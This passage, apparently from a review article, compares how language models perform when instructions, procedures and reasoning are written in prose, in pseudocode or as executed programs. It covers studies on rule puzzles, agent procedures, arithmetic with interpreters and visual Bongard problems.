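| Mixtral | 48.2 / 44.7 | 53.8 / 59.1 | 56.4 / 53.3 | 39.6 / 47.4 | 30.2 / 44.7 |
| Mistral | 35.7 / 33.3 | 43.6 / 49.9 | 47.4 / 53.8 | 48.8 / 51.3 | 47.9 / 48.8 |

Code prompts scored higher than prose in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gains were on the longer BoardgameQA puzzles, where GPT-3.5 improved by 18 and 23 points. But GPT-3.5 lost 8 points on ShARC, and the two smaller models did slightly worse with code on ConditionalQA. Errors in converting the prose to code probably did not cause the ShARC loss, because GPT-3.5 converted nine of ten sampled ShARC items perfectly.

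Some of the large gains came from models answering "not enough information" less often. With prose, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral gave this answer too often on BoardgameQA. Puerto and colleagues suggest that code made it less frequent by pointing to a specific variable that held the answer.

To find out which features of the code mattered, the researchers had it translated back into concise prose that kept the list of important facts and the clearly stated conditions but dropped the programming syntax. If the syntax had caused the gain, the translated prose should have scored about as low as the original text. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on the development sets, which are separate from the test sets above.

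| Dataset | Code minus original prose (points) | Code minus prose translated from code (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | +1.1 | +4.7 |
| BoardgameQA, 1 step | +15.4 | +1.4 |
| BoardgameQA, 2 steps | +22.1 | +5.4 |
| BoardgameQA, 3 steps | +16.1 | +3.7 |

Puerto and colleagues concluded that code syntax itself contributes to the improvement. The results are consistent with that, but on BoardgameQA the translated prose kept most of the gain. Clearly restating the facts and conditions seems to have helped much more than writing them in code. The conversion also gave the model an extra pass over the problem, which it did not get with the original prose prompt.

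Replacing meaningful names in the code with anonymous ones lowered GPT-3.5's score on BoardgameQA by 4 to 7 points. Substituting code unrelated to the puzzle lowered it by 7 to 10 points, though the model still scored above its average with the original prose. Removing the comments, which contained the original sentences, lowered it by 5 to 17 points. The program was therefore most useful alongside the prose and a poor replacement for it.

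These figures are rough. The researchers ran each of these tests only once. The comparison with the original prose uses two runs, and GPT-3.5's prose scores on the three-step puzzles had a standard deviation of 13 points across those two runs.

Puerto and colleagues also interrupted GPT-3.5 after each sentence of its reasoning and asked about the facts in the puzzle. On three-step puzzles that it went on to solve, it got 54 percent of these questions wrong when working from prose and 14 percent when working from code. The prose version asked whether a statement was true, while the code version asked for the value of a variable, so some of the difference may come from how easy each kind of question was to answer.

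Code's advantage was largest with one solved example per type of answer and shrank as the researchers added more examples. Like the contrast between Mishra's results and Zhang's, this suggests that a program format helps most when the prompt gives the model little other guidance.

### Workplace procedures for agents

In *FlowBench*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the format of a procedure affects how well an agent chooses each step, often while a customer changes the request. They collected 51 scenarios, such as booking a flight, repairing gas equipment or processing an invoice, and wrote each procedure in prose. GPT-4 converted the prose into Python-style pseudocode and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. People then checked that the three versions agreed.

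The agents were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 played the customer, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the agent had achieved all of the customer's goals. A baseline agent received descriptions of the available tools but no procedure. Each cell in the table shows two success rates, averaged over three runs. The first is for an agent that received the procedure for only one scenario, and the second is for an agent that received the procedures for every scenario in its role.

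| Model | No procedure (%) | Prose (%) | Pseudocode (%) | Flowchart (%) | Pseudocode minus prose (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 / 34.2 | 41.7 / 40.9 | 43.2 / 38.2 | 42.7 / 40.1 | +1.5 / −2.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 31.9 / 31.1 | 41.5 / 36.8 | 37.8 / 37.3 | 40.6 / 39.4 | −3.7 / +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.8 / 22.4 | 37.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 24.1 | 34.9 / 24.7 | −5.7 / −1.1 |

Having a procedure helped every model, but pseudocode had no consistent advantage over prose. Pseudocode did worse in four of the six comparisons, most clearly for GPT-3.5-Turbo with a single scenario. The benchmark has 335 single-scenario conversations, and Xiao and colleagues used only the longer ones for this test. At a success rate of 40 percent, one run over 335 conversations would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so most of the differences between formats could be due to chance.

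Flowcharts had an advantage in a narrower test that gave the agent a correct conversation up to some point and scored only its next action. They scored 4 to 11 points above prose on choosing the right tool with the right inputs, while pseudocode was mostly within 2 points of prose. This advantage nearly disappeared when the agents had to complete whole conversations.

The agents' mistakes help explain why the format made so little difference to success. A program-like format should help most with the order of steps, which was rarely the problem. With a single scenario, wrong order accounted for 3.3 percent of GPT-4-Turbo's failures with prose, 1.9 percent with pseudocode and 0.9 percent with flowcharts. Skipped steps caused more than half of the failures in every format, and incorrect tool use caused most of the rest.

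Converting the prose to pseudocode may have made the tools slightly harder to use. In the flight-booking scenario, the prose refers to a tool called `checkAvailability`, but the pseudocode calls it `check_availability`. An agent that copied the wrong spelling would fail, although it also had a separate description of each tool. GPT-4-Turbo did best when it received all three versions together, with success rates of 45.3 percent on single scenarios and 43.4 percent across scenarios, each about 4 points higher than with the best single format.

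Li, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, reported a clearer gain. Their software converted 500 "skills", which are prose instruction files that an agent looks up while it works, into a mixture of text and pseudocode. Each converted skill could contain a typed description, which lists a procedure's inputs, outputs and conditions much as a function header does, and exact commands to copy, such as `heat {obj} with {appliance}`.

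The test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet. GPT-4o-mini played 134 games with each library under three random seeds, taking at most 30 actions per game. The prose baseline was Graph-of-Skills, an existing system for finding relevant skills.

| Games won | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 99 | Total of 402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose skills | 16 | 16 | 15 | 47 (11.7%) |
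| Converted skills | 30 | 30 | 22 | 82 (20.4%) |

The agent won more games with the converted skills than with the prose under every seed, for an overall gain of 8.7 points. It also had about 23 percent less text to read. Every seed used the same 134 games, so the 402 results provide less independent evidence than results from 402 different games would. But the difference was also statistically significant for seed 42 alone, where the agent won 18 games only with the converted skills and 4 only with the prose.

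The conversion changed more than the format, so the effect was not due to format alone. Some of the original skills had examples with the command `put`, which the game doesn't accept, and the conversion replaced it with `move`. The new files were also shorter and listed the exact commands first. In 37 percent of the games, the rewriting changed which skill the search ranked first.

In another test with seed 42, Li and colleagues separated some of these changes by keeping the search results fixed and varying only what the agent read afterwards.

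| What the agent read | Games won of 134 |
|---|---|
| Complete converted skill | 30 |
| Converted skill without the typed descriptions | 25 |
| Prose cut to the same length as the converted skill | 18 |
| Full prose | 16 |
| Converted skill without the exact commands | 13 |

Most of the gain came from giving the agent exact, correct commands that were easy to find, which an editor could also have put at the top of a prose file. The agent won fewer games with typed descriptions but no commands than it did with prose, even though the descriptions are the part that most resembles a program. Adding the descriptions to the commands raised the total from 25 to 30, but that difference is too small to establish from a single run. Shortening the prose barely helped.

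GPT-4o-mini was also a weak agent for this game. Li and colleagues note that the prose baseline's developers reported 93.6 percent on the 134 games with the stronger GPT-5-Codex, which leaves little room for a better format to raise the score.

On ten programming and office tasks from another benchmark, SkillsBench, GPT-5-Codex solved three with the converted skills and two with Graph-of-Skills, both search-based, and four with direct access to the whole prose library. Ten tasks are too few to rank these options. GPT-5-Codex solved one task with the converted skills that it did not solve with Graph-of-Skills. The original prose file for that task was too long for the agent's display limit, so the agent never saw the end of it, while the shorter converted file fit within the limit.

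### Pseudocode as a step toward finished code

When the task is to write a program, pseudocode can supply part of the solution. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) presents a benchmark that could measure how much this helps. Each of its 300 programming tasks has a prose description, matching pseudocode, a working Python program and tests, and a model can receive the description, the pseudocode or both.

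In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro either wrote a program for a task directly or wrote pseudocode first, turned it into a program, and then wrote and ran tests. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.31 with direct writing to 4.78 with the staged process. This doesn't show whether pseudocode alone helps, because the tests or the additional work could also have produced the improvement. The scoring also rewarded programs for following the benchmark's pseudocode, which favors a process that plans in pseudocode.

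Rahman and colleagues report no separate scores for the three kinds of input, so their results don't show how much format changes accuracy. Even with those scores, a gain from the pseudocode would be hard to attribute to format, because the pseudocode also supplies a method.

### How the gains compare with ordinary rewording

A change of format always changes the wording too, so it helps to know how much rewording alone can change results when the instruction stays in prose. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this for coding agents in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* Developers often keep standing instructions for these agents in a file called AGENTS.md. The researchers added one rule to such files, telling the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed.

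The rule had four wordings. The direct version began with "Add the comment", and another version added a reason. The conditional version began with "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition began with "Never". Each agent attempted each of the 86 tasks three times per wording. A session counted as a success only if every function the agent added or modified carried the comment. Sessions without any such function didn't count.

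| Model | Direct (%) | With a reason (%) | Conditional (%) | Prohibition (%) | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 | 54.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Rewording one sentence changed Claude Opus 5's success rate by 14 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 54. The best wording varied by model, with Sonnet 5 doing best with the direct version and gpt-oss-120b with the version that gave a reason. In all three cases where wording made a clear difference, the conditional version did worse than both of these. The conditional version is also the closest to an `if` statement, but this is weak evidence of how the agents would handle the rule as actual code.

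This yardstick is imperfect because Tsuchida and colleagues measured whether agents remembered one rule throughout a session, which may be more sensitive to wording than accuracy on a question. They also used only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may be specific to those sentences. But a comparison between one prose prompt and one program has the same problem. Almost all the format gaps in the experiments above are smaller than 14 points, and a different prose wording might have reduced, removed or reversed them.

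The next table compares the results by task and model, together with the other changes that came with each conversion.

| What the researchers converted | Where it helped | Where it hurt or made little difference | What changed besides the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions without examples | CodeGen on all groups of tasks; BLOOM on classification and text generation | BLOOM on question answering | The pseudocode stated the task twice |
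| Questions with many examples | `code-davinci-002` and `text-davinci-002` on ordering steps and WinoGrande | All three OpenAI models on summarization; most question answering | Some prompts asked for the answer in a different form |
| Rules with conditions | GPT-3.5 and Mixtral on longer BoardgameQA puzzles; Mixtral and Mistral on ShARC | GPT-3.5 on ShARC; Mixtral and Mistral on ConditionalQA | The model restated the facts and took an extra pass |
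| Workplace procedures | No model consistently | GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse; GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo had mixed results | Some tool names changed |
| Skill files for a household game | GPT-4o-mini | No clear difference for GPT-5-Codex on ten other tasks | The conversion corrected commands, moved them to the top and shortened the files |

Accuracy improved most where the rewrite also added the most help, such as restated facts or corrected commands. The workplace procedures came closest to changing only the format, and there pseudocode was less accurate than prose slightly more often than it was more accurate.

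## Does the gain come from the program format or from running the program?

A model that can use an interpreter often scores higher than one that reasons in words, but the two differ in more than format. The first writes its working as a program instead of sentences, and software carries out the steps instead of the model. Because an interpreter makes no arithmetic mistakes, the higher score may not be evidence that code is an easier format for the model.

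To separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it, researchers need a third condition in which the model writes a program and works out the result itself. Comparing its accuracy with that of reasoning in words shows the effect of the code, and comparing it with the accuracy when an interpreter runs the program shows the effect of execution.

### Early comparisons

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) included this third condition when testing OpenAI's Codex on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Codex solved 65.6 percent of the problems by reasoning in words and 72.0 percent by writing Python for an interpreter to run. When it had to write the Python and work out the result itself, without the interpreter, it solved 23.2 percent, slightly more than the 19.7 percent it solved when answering with no intermediate steps.

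The researchers concluded that the gain came mainly from the interpreter. But their test put code at a disadvantage, because the model went straight from the program to the answer. The sentence "2 packs of 3 balls is 6" already includes the result of the multiplication, but after writing `balls += 2 * 3` the model still has to calculate it.

In one condition of *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote out these calculations, recording the value of each variable as it went through its program. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K and on the algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

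| How the model reached the answer | GSM8K (%) | Algorithmic tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No working | 16 | 41 |
| Reasoning in words | 63 | 71 |
| Program, then the answer | 22 | 50 |
| Program, then the value of each variable, then the answer | 45 | 58 |
| Program run by Python | 71 | 80 |

Tracking the variables doubled the model's score on GSM8K, but the model still scored higher when it reasoned in words. Code was therefore a worse format for this model, but having an interpreter run the code more than made up the difference. Behind these averages, the results varied widely between tasks. On long arithmetic expressions, the model scored 48 percent in words, 0 percent when it tracked the variables in its own program, and 100 percent when Python ran the program. On questions about when someone could have been somewhere, it scored 60 percent in words and 93 percent with a program, whether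 the model or Python ran it.

GPT-4's scores across all 23 tasks varied less by method when it had no solved examples. It scored 78 percent in words, 75 percent when it simulated its own code and 82 percent with Python.

An interpreter also can't run steps that nobody can write as code, such as judging whether a sentence is sarcastic. On the language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, text-davinci-003 averaged 18 percent with Python alone and 74 percent when it worked in words. Programs that classify Bongard images, which are drawings sorted by a visual rule, have the same problem if a step depends on a model's interpretation of the image. Li and colleagues ran each line in Python where possible and had the model supply the results of the other lines. This raised the average over all 23 tasks to 84 percent, compared with 72 percent for words.

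### The same problem by three routes

Tong and colleagues made the most careful version of this comparison. Each problem was always stated in words, and they obtained three answers to it:

1. **Words:** The model reasoned in words and gave an answer. The prompt told it not to use code.
2. **Simulated code:** The model wrote a Python function, worked through it in words and gave an answer.
3. **Executed code:** Python ran the function that the model had just written for the simulation.

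The prompts for words and for simulated code were as similar as possible apart from the instruction to write and simulate a program.

The test had 1,113 problems across 40 tasks, including arithmetic, graph problems, string matching and route planning. Six models attempted each problem with three random seeds, which gave 20,034 sets of three answers, with one answer in words, one from simulated code and one from executed code in each set. On average, the models got 17.21 percent right in words, 17.37 percent with simulated code and 48.84 percent with executed code.

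Simulated code scored 0.15 points higher than words (95 percent confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), so any average effect of the code was very small. Executed code scored 31.47 points higher than simulated code (interval 29.20 to 33.71).

| Model | Words (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) | Simulated minus words (points) | Executed minus simulated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 | +0.3 | +23.5 |
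| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 | +0.7 | +33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 | −0.1 | +29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 | −1.2 | +36.1 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 | +0.5 | +28.9 |

Running the code helped every model by at least 23 points, while writing it helped some models slightly and hurt others. GPT-4o-mini's loss of 1.2 points and Codestral's gain of 0.8 were both statistically significant when tested separately, so the average near zero may combine small effects in opposite directions.

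In 33.08 percent of attempts, Python got the right answer from a program that the model simulated incorrectly. In 1.61 percent, the model was right and Python was wrong. The difference between these figures is the interpreter's 31.47-point lead. When a model's program produced the right answer, the model itself still got it wrong about two-thirds of the time. Models rarely corrected for a bad program, and even the 1.61 percent may overstate how often they did, because a model can ignore its program and answer from the question.

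Running a faulty program in Python did not correct it either. Of the failed runs, 70 percent returned a wrong answer without crashing or running out of time, usually because the program did not solve the problem in the question.

The size of the interpreter's lead depended heavily on the type of problem.

| Type of problem | Problems | Words (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
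| Basic arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Tasks whose work grows in line with the input | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Tasks whose work grows with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Hard optimization problems, such as finding the shortest tour | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Ten other tasks, including some sorting and scheduling | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

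The largest lead, 53 points, was on optimization. The Python programs could call PuLP, a library that solves some of these problems with one command. A program that calls PuLP leaves the model few steps to simulate, so the lead may come partly from the library's algorithms and not only from reliable execution.

The last row is odd because no program from any model solved any of its 106 problems. The tasks may have been too hard, or the grading may have rejected correct answers. Without these problems, the three averages would be about 19, 19 and 54 percent, so the overall result does not change.

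Low scores limit what the comparison can show about code, though, because no format will help much if a model has almost no chance of finishing a calculation by hand. Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on 350 problems, but they left out different numbers of responses for each route. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 percent in words, 41.4 percent with simulated code and 54.0 percent with executed code. It is unclear whether code helped Claude Opus 4.6, because its simulated-code score covers only 158 responses, compared with 330 for words. Its reported scores were 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5 percent, but if the missing responses counted as wrong, they would be 49.7, 33.1 and 30.6 percent, and words would be best.

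These results concern programs that models write for themselves, so they don't show what happens when a tester supplies the program, as La Malfa and colleagues did. In Tong's test, the model had to find the method first, whichever route it used. The models also simulated their code in words, so simulating code may have involved much of the same reasoning as solving the problem in words.

### A theorem about words and code

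Tong and colleagues also offer a mathematical model to explain why words and simulated code scored about the same. It divides the working for a problem into a core, which determines the answer, and surface variation. In the card game, the core is the starting total, the cards and the rule for even and odd numbers. Surface variation in code includes variable names and layout. They assume prose has more surface variation than code, because people can phrase a step in many ways, such as "subtract 1", "take one away" or "the total drops by one".

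In symbols, B is the core, U is the surface variation in code, and η is the extra variation in prose. Each is a list of numbers.

- working in code = (B, U)
- working in prose = (B, U + η)
- correct answer = θ·B + ε

θ is a fixed list of weights and ε is random noise. The key assumption is that the surface does not affect the answer. U averages zero for any given core, η averages zero for any given core and U, and ε averages zero for any given core and surface.

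The model's prediction is a weighted sum, a·B + v·(surface), where a and v are its weights on the core and the surface. The theorem is that for every choice of a and v, the expected squared error with code is no larger than with prose. The proof is short. The core contributes the same error in both formats. The surface adds a penalty that depends on how much it varies, and the extra variation in prose makes that penalty larger:

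error with prose − error with code = average of (v·η)²

A square can't be negative, so the difference can't be either. Suppose there is one surface feature and the model gives it a weight v of 0.5. If the feature's variance is 1 in code and 4 in prose, the penalties are 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 and 0.5² × 4 = 1. If the model ignores the surface, v is zero and the formats tie. Under the theorem, code therefore does at least as well as prose.

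The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. If code were prose plus extra variation, such as brackets and type declarations, the same proof would show that prose is never worse. The theorem also assumes that the model uses the same weights for both formats, although a real model may have learned to read one better than the other. It concerns squared error in a linear predictor, while the experiment measured whether a far more complicated system answered correctly.

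Surface features may also carry useful information. Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their example programs with random characters and removed the comments. On two reasoning tasks, Codex then did worse with Python than in words, even though neither change affects how a program runs. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may fail if prose contains useful signals, if code leaves out something relevant, or if the model exploits structure outside the core. Prose can also do better in practice, as it did for GPT-4 on textbook algorithms and in the goods exchange, although those tests supplied the procedure.

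To test the idea on real models, the researchers translated the models' code back into prose and added it to the question. If code preserved everything useful, this translated reasoning should have helped as much as reasoning the models originally wrote in prose. Across three models, the researchers found no significant difference between the two. But in the detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the translated reasoning always did worse. The model scored 39.0 percent with the question alone, 52.0 percent with translated reasoning and 56.5 percent with original reasoning. On a smaller set of problems, the shortfall was 13 points when the translator had no examples and about 6 points when it had five, so at least some of the loss came from the translation rather than the code.

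### Newer models and longer calculations

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 on a puzzle that can be made arbitrarily long. A hidden formula has many terms, each true when certain inputs are all 1. The output shows whether an odd number of terms are true. The model receives the first terms and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term among 220 possible answers by canceling the effect of the known terms in every row.

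| Known terms | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code execution | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

(Server errors prevented four more answers from Sol 5.6 with 255 terms.) Even models much stronger than Tong's gained a great deal from an interpreter once the calculation was long enough. This comparison again changes both the format and the executor, but a follow-up with two small Qwen3 models separates them. After a model had solved a puzzle with 31 known terms by running code, the researchers left its program and the output in the conversation, turned off code execution and gave the model data for the next term. The two models were right in 0.2 and 0.4 percent of 500 attempts, no better than guessing, and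 three chances to revise did not help. They gained nothing from a successful program when they had to execute it themselves. The same models scored near chance on long puzzles without a program, so the test could have shown that having one helps, but not that it hurts.

### Arithmetic in words, Python and Lean

Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, compared solutions written in words, Python and Lean, a language mathematicians use to check proofs but which served here as a calculator. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 1,353 math questions, one copy per solution format. They then tested each copy on the same 500 word problems with six-digit numbers, using software to run the Python and Lean programs.

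| Operations in the problem | Words (%) | Python (%) | Lean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 100 | 98 |
| 3 | 49 | 100 | 98 |
| 4 | 46 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 17 | 93 | 96 |
| 6 | 11 | 87 | 86 |
| All | 38.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |

Python and Lean look quite different, but with an interpreter for each, the choice between them made almost no difference to accuracy. Both were right on 459 questions, only Python was right on 16, and only Lean was right on 14.

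The lead of more than 56 points over words can't be divided so neatly between the program format and running the program, because no copy of the model simulated its own program. But another part of the study gives a strong clue. Liu and Ran tested two larger models, without training them, on 2,000 problems with numbers of three to six digits. Matching problems had the same operations in the same order, so longer numbers made the arithmetic harder without changing the method. The table averages each model's scores over problems with two to six operations.

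| Digits per number | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, words / Lean (%) | Qwen3.5-27B, words / Lean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.2 / 98.2 | 91.4 / 96.2 |
| 4 | 85.4 / 96.6 | 88.0 / 97.8 |
| 5 | 86.0 / 98.6 | 56.8 / 96.6 |
| 6 | 87.8 / 98.0 | 46.0 / 97.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B was less accurate in words than in Lean, by 5 points with three-digit numbers and by 52 points with six-digit numbers. Organizing the solution as a program should help about equally in both cases, so most of the growth in Lean's lead probably came from having Lean do the arithmetic. The story around each calculation also changed with the size of the numbers, which could explain a little of the growth. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. When they put very large numbers into GSM8K problems, Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6 to 20.1 percent in words but only from 72.0 to 61.5 percent with Python. In 16 of 25 cases they examined,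 its reasoning in words was nearly the same with small and large numbers.

The comparison understates how well current models can do with words, because Liu and Ran turned off the longer internal reasoning these models can do before they answer.

Models still wrote bad programs even though the arithmetic was reliable. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 86.5 percent accuracy in Lean with two operations to 19.5 percent with six, although over 91 percent of its programs still ran. On another set of math questions, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 80.7 percent with Lean and 85.7 percent in words, and about 11 percent of its programs failed to run.

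### A workplace procedure with outside bookkeeping

In all these experiments, either the model or an interpreter did the whole calculation. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, studied an arrangement in between. Their agents handled customer requests under standard operating procedures, the written rules that a company's staff must follow. Software converted each procedure into a program, and a second piece of software, the runtime, kept track of the agent's place in it. A shortened version of one program for a bank looks like this:

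```
apply_credit_card:
    get the customer's username, assets and income
    result = check_username_exists(username)
    if result is not true: refuse the request
    submit the application
```

When the agent reaches the username check, it signals the runtime, which then shows it only the instructions for that check. When the agent reports the result, the runtime stores it and moves the agent to the next line. The agent still talks to the customer, uses the bank's tools and judges the evidence, so the runtime can't prevent a mistaken judgment.

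The researchers compared three ways of giving the procedure to an agent: the benchmark's official prose, the complete program as text, and the program with the runtime. The main test had 125 banking tasks, and in 86 of them the right response was to refuse.

| Model | Official prose (%) | Program as text (%) | Program with runtime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
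| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

The program text never did worse than the official prose and helped two models significantly. But the conversion had also added content, such as which tool to use for each check and which checks require the customer to log in first. Yu and colleagues therefore also wrote the official content as code and the expanded content as prose.

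| Model | Official content, prose / code (%) | Expanded content, prose / code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 / 84.8 | 88.0 / 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 / 52.8 | 68.0 / 68.8 |

In this comparison of supplied descriptions, writing the official content as code raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.4 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 12.8. When the content was complete and well organized, prose and code scored within 2 points of each other for both models. Code may have helped DeepSeek mainly by making the order of the checks clear, which better prose could also do. Adding the tool instructions to the end of the official prose raised its score only to 76.8 percent, so the organization seems to have mattered more than the extra facts.

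The converted versions also differed in language, with Chinese headings and connecting text around rules that stayed in English. When the researchers used English throughout, Qwen2.5-7B's loss from code shrank to 5.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Further tests separated the runtime's bookkeeping from its effect on what the agent sees. In one, the agent had to report every step to the runtime but could always see the whole program. In another, the runtime showed the current step above the whole program.

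| Banking tasks completed (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program as text | 86.4 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| Whole program, with bookkeeping | 85.6 | 74.4 | 68.0 |
| Current step first, whole program below | 89.6 | 55.2 | – |
| Current step only (full runtime) | 92.8 | 54.4 | 48.8 |

Bookkeeping by itself made no significant difference to any of the three models. DeepSeek's gain came from having the current step shown prominently, and a larger test on 819 tasks from banking and six other fields supports this. DeepSeek completed 88.2 percent of the tasks with the program as text, 91.0 percent with the current step first, and 92.9 percent with only the current step. All of the improvement came from refusing requests that it should refuse.

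The same display harmed the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking things after it had finished the task, and the benchmark marked some of those attempts wrong even though the outcome was right. Counting them as successes would raise its score with the runtime to 64.0 percent, still 11 points below its score with the program as plain text. The runtime also nearly doubled the number of tokens DeepSeek read per banking task, from 86,000 with the program as text to about 169,000.

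## What happens when the input includes images?

A vision-language model can get the facts from a picture and the rule from text. A direct test of format would show the model a photo of the cards 4, 3 and 6 and ask for the total, changing only whether the card rule is written in prose or in Python.

Few published experiments come close to testing whether models follow a visual rule better from prose or from a program. Most keep the rule in prose and change how the model works out its answer, or they replace the picture with a text version of the same problem, so they provide only indirect evidence.

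### The closest comparisons

The closest to a direct test is a matching task in *SciTextures* (2025), a collection of visual patterns with the scientific models and code that generate them. Vision-language models saw images of a pattern and had to choose the process that produced it, given either as code or as a written description. Most models scored far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and they did about as well with code as with descriptions. Adding comments to the code made little difference.

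But a model can match a pattern to a program without running it. The models' explanations mostly mentioned general features inferred from the code, such as smooth transitions. Recognizing that a program will draw something smooth is much easier than carrying out its steps, so format could still matter when a task requires exact execution.

A typical puzzle in *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", then asks what follows. The rules were always sentences, while the facts could be sentences, speech or simple diagrams. Four small open models averaged about 96 percent when the deciding fact was a sentence and about 81 percent when it was a diagram. Keeping the diagram but rewriting the rule as `if curious: purple = True` would make the puzzle a direct test of prose against code.

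Current models score low enough on harder visual tasks that a gap between formats could show up. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) has 102 tasks in which a model learns a rule or procedure from a mixture of text and images, then applies it to new images. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 26.5 percent. Many of the failed answers were partly right but missed a coordinate, a row or a step.

*From Abstraction to Action* (2026) compares two ways of carrying out prose instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a pattern on a board, either by naming the tiles directly or through HEXAGEN, which expresses the instruction as a program. In some runs, the model also received a picture of the board after each step. The table shows F1 scores for its boards, measured against the correct ones over 446 instructions.

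| Method | Without a picture | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Naming tiles directly | 0.864 | 0.830 |
| HEXAGEN program | 0.902 | 0.896 |

The program method did better than direct placement both with and without the picture, and the picture helped neither method. On a stricter measure that required the whole board to be right, the picture lowered direct placement's score by more than 12 points. Since the instructions were always in prose, the program method's lead comes from what the model wrote and how the program was carried out, and doesn't show how well the model reads programs.

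### Bongard problems in words and in programs

In 1970, Mikhail Bongard published a set of visual puzzles now called Bongard problems. Each has twelve drawings in two groups of six. The drawings in one group follow a rule that those in the other group break, or the two groups follow contrasting rules. One puzzle has triangles in one group and quadrilaterals in the other. In another, the shapes have a narrow "neck" that is horizontal in one group and vertical in the other. The solver sees only the drawings and has to find the rule.

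Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on these puzzles. In one experiment they gave the models the true rule in words, so the models didn't have to discover it. The models also saw five labeled drawings from each group and had to classify the remaining two. The researchers repeated this six times per puzzle so that the models classified every drawing once.

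In the first condition, the model looked at the drawings and reasoned in words. In the second, it wrote Python programs to classify them. Here is an invented program for a puzzle that separates elongated shapes from compact ones:

```python
def classify_image(image, cutoff):
    shape = find_shape(image)
    roundness = 4 * pi * area(shape) / perimeter(shape) ** 2
    return roundness < cutoff    # True means elongated
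```

A circle has a roundness of 1, a square about 0.79, and a bar ten times as long as it is wide about 0.26. The rule "elongated" doesn't specify a cutoff, so the model suggested a range, and a search procedure took 15 steps to find the value that best separated the labeled drawings.

The model wrote ten programs per puzzle and could revise them once if they made mistakes on the labeled drawings. A program qualified if it classified at least 90 percent of those drawings correctly. The best qualifying programs then voted on the two test drawings.

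| Accuracy with the true rule (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, words / programs | Programs minus words (points) | GPT-4o, words / programs | Programs minus words (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
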